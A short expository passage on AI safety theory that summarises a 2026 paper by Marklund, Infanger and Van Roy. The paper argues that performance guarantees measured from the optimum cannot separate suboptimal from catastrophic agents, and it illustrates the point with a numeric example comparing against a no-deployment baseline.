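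An error term measured from the optimum still doesn't show how bad the errors are. A robot that drops 5% of its parcels has the same failure rate as one that sets fire to 5% of them. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that results of this kind can't distinguish merely suboptimal performance from catastrophic performance. They propose two other reference points. One is the value of the future if nobody deploys the agent, and the other is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences, which is typically far worse.

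Suppose the outcome without an agent is worth 100 to people, and an outcome in which they lose everything they value is worth 0. An agent that breaks a vase might lower the value to 99, while one that undoes most of what people have built might lower it to 5. If the best possible agent would achieve 1,000, proving that an agent achieves at least 5% of the optimum guarantees only 50, which is half of what people would have had without the agent.
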